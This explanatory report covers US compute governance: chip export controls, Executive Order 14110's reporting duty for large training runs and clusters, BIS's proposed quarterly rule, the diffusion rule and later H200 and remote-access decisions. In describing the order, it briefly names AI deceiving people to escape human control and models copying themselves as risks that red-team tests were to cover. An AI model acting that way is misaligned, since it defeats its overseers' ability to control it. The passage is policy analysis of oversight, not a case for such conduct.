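# Support for chip export controls alongside opposition to domestic compute oversight in the United States

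## Compute as a point of control, at home and abroad

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the chips that supply it. The United States government has tried to control it both abroad and at home. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has rewritten those rules several times since. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required American companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters (groups of chips that work as a single system) to the government. That requirement ended in January 2025.

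Many of the politicians and analysts who wanted to cut China off from chips had opposed the reporting duty or welcomed its end. The combination looks odd at first because both policies depend on a government's ability to find chips, count them and keep them from people, which it cannot do with most other ingredients of AI.

### Why governments regulate chips

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, which is very hard to contain once it is released. The US government tried to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA in the 1970s and failed. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that chips are different. Whoever physically holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable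 to others.

Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip when they wrote, draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A data centre on that scale needs permits, a power allocation and a building that usually shows up on satellite images, though an owner could perhaps put one underground. The bigger limitation is that satellite images don't show which jobs the chips are running, or for whom. That information has to come from the owner or the customer, which is the practical argument for a reporting duty.

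The chip supply chain also depends on a few firms at several points. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. *What you need to know about AI chips*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, still describes a single company in Taiwan as doing almost all of the manufacturing. Nvidia probably dominates chip design less than it did. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s.

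Frontier developers, who build the most capable models, need chips in quantities that are hard to buy quietly. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported 25,000 of the newer A100s for GPT-4 in 2023. By late May 2026, a single Meta site, Prometheus, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record for one site had been doubling every seven months since August 2024.

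Outsiders can make a rough count of chips, which nobody could do for algorithms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws its sales totals from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in May 2026 at around 20 million H100 equivalents, so Prometheus alone held nearly 4 percent of it. These numbers are rough, and the unit hides differences between chips because it converts them by peak speed on one kind of arithmetic.

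Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's ownership data, which misses some chips. A legal obligation on companies in the United States could therefore cover far more of the world's compute than China has. Export controls target China's share, and if they succeed, their main effect is to keep that share small relative to the American one.

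### FLOP, the rule of thumb and thresholds

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, which is easily confused with the speed of a chip or cluster, measured in operations per second and written as FLOP/s or FLOPS. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, however, and large training runs typically use 30 to 50 percent of top speed, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the methods behind its database of models.

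There is a way to estimate the total without knowing anything about the hardware. For the language models behind chatbots, the usual rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often a word or part of a word. The six comes from counting operations. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of two operations. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the derivation, which leaves out some parts of the model and a term that depends on the length of the text. That term was small for the models in the study.

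Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 x 10^13) would take about 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP, which is six times the product of those two numbers. A cluster of 25,000 A100s, the number reportedly used for GPT-4, would need about 445 days to do this at 40 percent of top speed.

When applying the rule to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active for each token, the same example would come to 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP.

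A factor of ten like that can matter in law, because some legal duties apply only above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26 operations for a training run, and the European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25. The trillion-parameter model in the example is above both, while the mixture-of-experts version would be above the European threshold but well below the American one.

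Thresholds for clusters use speed instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours building the means to pause AI development, cites 10^20 operations per second as a figure that recurs in regulatory proposals. Around 320,000 A100s would reach that speed in theory. Such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation training run in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of it.

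Compute is a blunt measure, but models have tended to improve smoothly as developers train them with more of it. Sastry and colleagues caution that this trend predicts general performance better than it predicts any particular ability. Heim and Koessler's other reasons for using compute are mostly practical. A developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can confirm it without revealing the customer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves small firms alone. Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they would use a threshold only to pick out models for a closer look.

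The number of models above a compute threshold can grow quickly. The first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with over 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, a month after the US reporting requirement ended. If the trend at the time of that analysis continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### Limits on foreigners, duties on Americans

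Foreign-facing controls limit what buyers and users abroad may obtain. They can cover chips, the tools for making chips, access to chips through cloud services, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). Domestic compute oversight requires companies in the United States to report large training runs or clusters, get a licence for them, or submit to checks. Sastry and colleagues class export controls under allocation (who gets compute) and reporting under visibility (what the government knows).

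The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, administers export controls. It decides which goods a company needs a licence to sell abroad, and to which buyers, and it grants or refuses those licences. Under the October 2022 chip rules, BIS would refuse licences for Chinese orders by default, according to The Wire China, a news magazine on China's economy. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also block a sale by a foreign manufacturer such as TSMC if American technology went into making the goods, even if they never enter the United States.

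BIS also proposed a domestic rule in 2024, which would have made the reporting duty a standing requirement. The proposal relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The best-known of these lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. The reporting duty used another, the power to survey industry, which lets the government require companies to answer questions about what they produce and could produce. An official can use this power to learn that a company plans a huge training run, but not to forbid it.

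So export controls were much more burdensome than the domestic reporting requirements, and part of that burden fell on American firms. According to The Wire China, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, even though Nvidia's sales there almost tripled in dollars. A general wish to leave American companies alone would not, by itself, lead anyone to support export controls and oppose reporting requirements.

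Domestic oversight could go far beyond reporting. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AI that matches or surpasses humans across the board, proposes that a federal agency register every training run in the United States above 10^25 FLOP. It also outlines a halt in which the executive branch would tell companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The halt would apply to firms anywhere that use American-made chips, which blurs the line between domestic and foreign controls. Executive Order 14110 also blurred this line. It sought to have American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, a duty on domestic firms whose purpose places it with the foreign-facing controls.

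### Four positions

A China hawk is someone who sees China as the United States' main rival and favours strong measures to restrict it. There are hawks in both parties. In January 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the top Democrat on the House select committee on China, and John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with a worldwide framework of chip limits. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) contrasts them with another bipartisan pair, the senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, who thought the limits would strengthen China's position.

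An AI safety advocate is mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, whichever country builds it. The harm could come from someone misusing a model or from developers failing to control one. Some people are both hawks and safety advocates, since a person can fear an AI catastrophe and also think a Chinese lead would make one more likely. It is also easy to support both policies, whatever label a person prefers. Lennart Heim, for example, co-wrote the case for training thresholds with Leonie Koessler. In 2025, as a researcher at RAND, he told The Wire China that even a half-strength version of Nvidia's next chip would vastly exceed the limits the Biden administration had set for China in 2023.

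Since neither label fixes a person's view of both policies, it is more useful to sort people by the policies themselves.

| | For domestic compute oversight | Against domestic compute oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **For export controls** | The Biden administration, which introduced both | The second Trump administration as of its July 2025 AI plan, after it had ended the reporting duty |
| **Against export controls** | A safety advocate who wants limits at home and fears that chip bans speed up a race with China | A chip seller that wants open markets abroad and no new duties at home |

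The two administrations are placed according to what they did or published. The entries in the bottom row are types, and placing real people there requires some caution, because opposing one export rule is different from opposing them all. Nvidia and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, both publicly attacked the January 2025 framework. But Sacks belongs in the top row, because the same post in which he demanded the framework's repeal also called for "aggressive steps" to stop the diversion of advanced chips to China.

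This report covers the upper right-hand cell of the table, which combines support for export controls with opposition to domestic oversight. Even the table's entry for this position, the July 2025 plan, fits imperfectly. The plan left the existing chip controls in place and proposed new ones on components for chipmaking tools. But by the end of August the administration had reversed its own ban on selling two AI chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and a chip from AMD, in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

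## What Executive Order 14110 made companies report, and how the duty ended

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies building the most powerful AI models and from anyone who owned a very large computing cluster.

### What companies had to tell the government

The duty for developers applied to any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and using deception to escape human control.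 A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The order, as published in the Federal Register (2023), required these companies to describe any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what they had done to fix those flaws.

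The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The interim wording did not require companies to run such tests.

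The duty for cluster owners was simpler and wider. Companies, other organisations and individuals had to report any large computing cluster they had or were acquiring, regardless of its use. They had to give its location and total computing power.

Biden asked the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters were large enough to require reporting, and to update the thresholds regularly. Until it did, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second.

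BIS sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Its notice of its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), refers to information the agency had collected and to "companies that completed the survey", but doesn't name those companies or state how many there were. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies that would have to report on future large models.

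A 2024 letter from the Software & Information Industry Association, *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, gives some idea of what BIS asked in its survey. The trade group suggested changes to questions about performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities and the role of outside evaluators. It also objected to a focus on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and wanted BIS to ask whether the right safeguards were in place. If the survey did cover all this, it covered much more than the number of chips and training runs.

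Few companies, if any, had a finished general-purpose model to report. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the order also covered planned training, so it probably applied to xAI's work on Grok-3. The duty ended before that model came out.

### The quarterly system that BIS proposed

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter, with some changes to the thresholds.

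| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Training run** | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| **Model trained mainly on biological sequences** | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| **Cluster speed** | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| **Connection between machines** | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
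| **Location of machines** | In a single data centre | No such condition |
| **Timing** | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

The networking test distinguished a cluster from a large number of chips with the same owner. Training one model on many machines requires very fast connections because data has to move between them constantly. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if one machine was linked to a second and the second to a third, the first and third also counted as connected. BIS tightened the test by raising the minimum speed to 300 gigabits per second, but it also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. A company could no longer have avoided the duty by splitting a cluster between two buildings with a fast enough link.

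Reports would have been due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that planned in April to start a large training run in September would have had to include it in its April report, which would have covered everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent the company questions on the subjects listed in the order, and on anything else about the safety of the models or risks to national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing from its answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

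After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone else in the United States.

The proposal would not have let BIS forbid a training run, and a company would not have had to wait for BIS to read its notice before starting one. BIS did mention possible further action, saying it wanted the information partly so that the government could decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models and could ensure adequate safeguards against theft or misuse by foreign adversaries. A company might reasonably have worried about what "ensure" would come to mean, but BIS would have needed some other legal power to act on it.

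### How large a cluster had to be

Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and cites Nvidia's data sheet. That is the chip's rating with sparsity, a shortcut that lets it skip some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, as BIS specified, the speed is half that, or about 990 trillion operations per second. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is therefore:

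10^20 / (9.9 x 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

BIS counted speed "without sparsity", which doubled the size of the cluster that a company could own without reporting it. If it had counted speed with sparsity, about 50,500 chips would have been enough to require a report.

The thresholds for clusters and training runs were fairly consistent with each other, since a cluster at the threshold would take about 29 days to complete a 10^26-operation training run at 40 percent of top speed. A developer with only 25,000 H100s could complete the same run in just under four months, and would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

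The threshold for biological models was far lower, at 10^23 operations. Many universities could afford the roughly 100 H100s needed to perform that many operations in the same 29 days, so this part of the order could have applied to laboratories with no ties to the big AI companies.

The count also depends on the number format, which BIS did not specify. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so counting 8-bit operations would bring the threshold back down to about 50,000 chips. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked BIS for consistent guidance on how to measure compute and said the definition of a "training run" was unclear. BIS had defined training as any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data, including later adjustments to a finished model.

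### Objections to the duty, and replies

Republicans in Congress objected first to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had invoked the act to get information from AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). The next month, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that there was "not a national emergency" on AI.

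A House subcommittee held a hearing on the order on 21 March 2024. In the transcript, House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the act is meant to secure critical goods in wartime or a temporary emergency, whereas AI is permanent, so the new powers had no natural end date. She also cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states, who argued that the act lets the government promote production but not act as a gatekeeper for new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that Biden had used a law meant to encourage production to curtail innovation.

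However, the critics tended to treat the act's separate powers as one. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that Biden relied on Title VII, which covers information-gathering, not Title I, the core power to compel companies. The passage of Title VII that BIS cited authorises the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and does not mention an emergency. BIS regularly surveys other industries, including semiconductors, under the same authority, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by another law firm, Steptoe. "Gatekeeper" was also the wrong word for BIS's role, since companies did not need permission for anything.

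The critics had a stronger case about the content of the reports. Surveys of industrial capacity don't normally cover whether a product can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. BIS argued that makers of military equipment were already building AI models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It added that the defence industry needed to prepare for enemies who might use such models. The first argument is convincing for cybersecurity and reliability, but weaker for tests for self-replication.

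The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

Critics also worried that the government would fail to protect the companies' secrets. R Street Institute's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* quotes Mace asking how the Commerce Department could protect the "crown jewel secrets" of AI companies when hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. At the same hearing, she cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports would give a foreign adversary a "target list" of American computing infrastructure.

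BIS replied in its notice that it would treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. That rule keeps a rival from getting a company's reports through a request for documents, but it doesn't protect them from hackers. BIS had also proposed that companies send their notices by email. SIIA warned that sending an encrypted attachment and its password in separate emails would be risky if someone got into the inbox. It suggested a secure portal instead, and wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated system.

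This was a good objection to how BIS planned to collect the reports, though that problem was fairly easy to fix. It was a weaker objection to having reports at all, because the order did not require companies to hand over their weights, code or training data. They did have to report where their clusters were and describe the security around the weights, which a foreign intelligence service would certainly want to know.

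Mace also argued from the same rivalry with China that motivates export controls. She said that losing the lead to China was the biggest national security risk in AI, and that a duty to share sensitive data could scare off new developers or drive them abroad. This is hard to believe for new developers, because BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Paperwork is unlikely to deter a start-up that already has 100,000 H100s. The possibility of tougher rules later is a more plausible deterrent, but Mace offered no evidence of its size.

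Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered by quoting an earlier witness, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury: "Brakes help you drive faster." He meant that rules can build the trust a new industry needs. That may be true in general, but a report to BIS that the public never sees would do little for public trust.

Companies that might have to file the reports complained mostly about the workload. BIS expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. CCIA and SIIA considered this far too low and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explained that a company would need input from the people who run its hardware, build and test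 its models, forecast customers' demand for compute and handle its legal affairs. Even ten times BIS's estimate, however, would amount to fewer than two full-time employees per company.

None of these three trade groups asked BIS to abandon the rule or challenged its legal basis in their comments, and CCIA expressed appreciation for BIS's efforts. This does not prove that the companies were happy, because trade groups have reasons to be polite to an office that also grants their members' export licences. But their requests were about frequency, security and clarity, and BIS could have met most of them without giving up the information it wanted.

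The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a technology policy think tank, questioned the thresholds, arguing that compute is a poor measure of risk because a model trained with a lot of compute may be harmless while a more efficient one is dangerous. It wanted BIS to base them on performance instead, as the government's AI Safety Institute was doing in draft guidelines on misuse. It was also concerned about open-source projects, where contributors may be scattered across several countries and nobody clearly owns the weights. Still, it agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

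BIS could not have used performance to trigger its six-month early notices, however, because there is no model to test before training starts. It could only have used performance to decide which finished models deserved more questions. The order also combined the two ideas to some extent, defining a dual-use foundation model by its dangerous abilities and using the compute threshold as a proxy for them until someone could test the model.

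Other safety advocates thought BIS had asked for too little. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He recommended broader reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies to pass on information, and a chip registry to track large collections of hardware. The registry would have brought the information collected through domestic oversight much closer to what export-control officials want to know about chips abroad.

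### January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025; Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The AI order was one of 78 Biden administration actions he revoked together. Order 14148's opening statement of purpose is about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, and gives no reason for ending the reporting duty in particular (Federal Register, 2025).

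Executive Order 14148 required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. But Trump could not repeal the Defense Production Act by executive order, and his order explicitly left departments' legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still survey AI developers, though it was no longer instructed to.

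Three days later Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179. The first order had already ended the reporting duty, but the two are easy to confuse because the second one's opening paragraph refers to revoking existing AI policies. Its main purpose was to replace those policies. According to the Federal Register (2025), the order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, which came out in July 2025.

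Section 5 of this second order required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all regulations and other actions taken under Executive Order 14110, including BIS's survey and proposed rule. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind, as the law allowed, anything the advisers found that might be inconsistent with the new policy. If an agency could not do this immediately, it was to grant companies all available exemptions until it could.

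On 20 January, the same day he revoked the order, Trump sought to tighten export controls. He signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *America First Trade Policy* (2025), telling the Secretaries of State and Commerce to review the export control system and recommend how to "identify and eliminate loopholes", especially any that let strategic goods, software, services and technology reach rivals of the United States. He also told them to look for ways to improve enforcement and get foreign countries to comply.

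The memorandum's section on export controls does not mention AI or chips, so it does not show how Trump wanted to treat any particular chip. It gave the Commerce Department until 1 April 2025 to deliver the recommendations.

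## The chip and cloud controls that China hawks backed

When Trump ordered that review of export controls in January 2025, BIS had been restricting chip sales to China for more than two years. A week earlier, it had announced limits on sales to almost the whole world. Over the next two years, the new administration dropped the worldwide limits, let China buy better chips than Biden had allowed, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

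### How an export control on a chip works

A company that wants to ship an AI chip abroad first has to work out how powerful the chip is by the government's measure, total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary, explains how to calculate it from the manufacturer's own figures. In simplified form:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second x bits in each number

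An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because each number has half as many bits. BIS's domestic reporting proposal did not adjust for the number of bits.

The first chip rules, in October 2022, covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and sold the result to China as the A800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. It also added a test that divides TPP by the chip's area, which caught some chips below that threshold. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of roughly 2,400, to stay within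 the new limits.

Until November 2026, a chip over the threshold needed an export licence for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also needed one, wherever it was going, if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

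BIS reviews export license applications under different standards. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a license unless the applicant gives it a good reason to grant one, and under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it has a good reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, it presumes neither outcome. The government can therefore loosen a control a great deal by changing the standard, without changing which chips the control covers.

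The Entity List adds restrictions on particular foreign companies and organisations. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, which make chips for other companies to sell, then needed a licence to supply them. The foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to foreign foundries.

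Listing a company did not automatically cover every firm it owned. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended this rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

Exporters do most of this checking themselves. BIS receives an application when a sale needs a licence, but may learn little about other sales.

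### The diffusion rule

The 2022 and 2023 rules let most countries buy advanced chips freely, including countries from which smugglers could send them on to China. The Biden administration responded on 13 January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with large exceptions.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how these controls would have worked. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence. BIS would presume approval for many other countries, up to a national cap, and presume denial for the most sensitive destinations. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could also place small orders without a licence, up to a total TPP of 26.9 million a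 year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also put a compute threshold into export law. It controlled the weights of "closed-weight" models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as the domestic reporting duty. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), sending such weights abroad would have required a licence unless an exception applied, and BIS would have presumed denial for destinations outside a list of allies. The control also covered some models that foreign developers trained on American chips.

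However, the reporting duty covered planned training runs, while the weights control applied only when someone wanted to send the finished model abroad. Under the diffusion rule alone, a developer could have trained a model of any size in Texas without telling BIS, as long as the weights stayed in the United States.

In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce them and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had wanted to keep the rule, but it also restricted sales to many countries that were not U.S. rivals.

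Replacing the diffusion rule took eighteen months. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft for another global licensing system, and BIS did not formally remove the diffusion rule from its regulations until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

### The H200 decision and the licensing records

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of chip power. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20. AMD could also sell its comparable chip, the MI325X.

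The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The MI325X narrowly qualified, with a TPP of 20,919.

The rule set conditions on these sales. According to the Federal Register (2026), a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exports also could not use factory capacity that would otherwise go to chips for American users. The buyer had to screen for unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory could test a sample from each batch.

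These conditions still allowed very large sales. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records under a provision of export control law that lets his committee publish them in the national interest. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter.

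That is more computing power than Meta had at its Prometheus site in May 2026. If China had about 10 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide that month, the approved chips would have raised its total by more than 40 percent. By this rough calculation, the H200 decision could have undone much of what the earlier controls were meant to achieve.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Mast's committee pointed out that all four were on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. This is less damning for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because of the timing. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon added those three in February 2026, withdrew the list, and restored their names in June, after the approvals.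 Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Commerce Department replied that its January 2026 rule imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants.

Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records marked the approved orders as not shipped. The first deliveries came in August, when China let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. At that point, China's import policy seems to have limited these chips more tightly than American export policy did. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

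### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one through a cloud company. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the cloud company did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

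The government first tried to identify the foreign customers of American cloud companies. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to write rules that would require the companies to verify these customers' identities. He was mainly concerned about hackers renting American servers. Executive Order 14110 added AI training in 2023, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both. The rule would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

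The department had not finished this rule when Biden left office. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction about AI training but left his own 2021 order in place.

Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority to control foreign rivals' access to chips through cloud services. BIS had lobbied for the bill, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill had not become law by November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on remote access anyway.

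BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it.

The main provision in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, summed across all the linked data centres that serve such companies. A data centre that already provided this much had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS reviews applications case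 by case. Services used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

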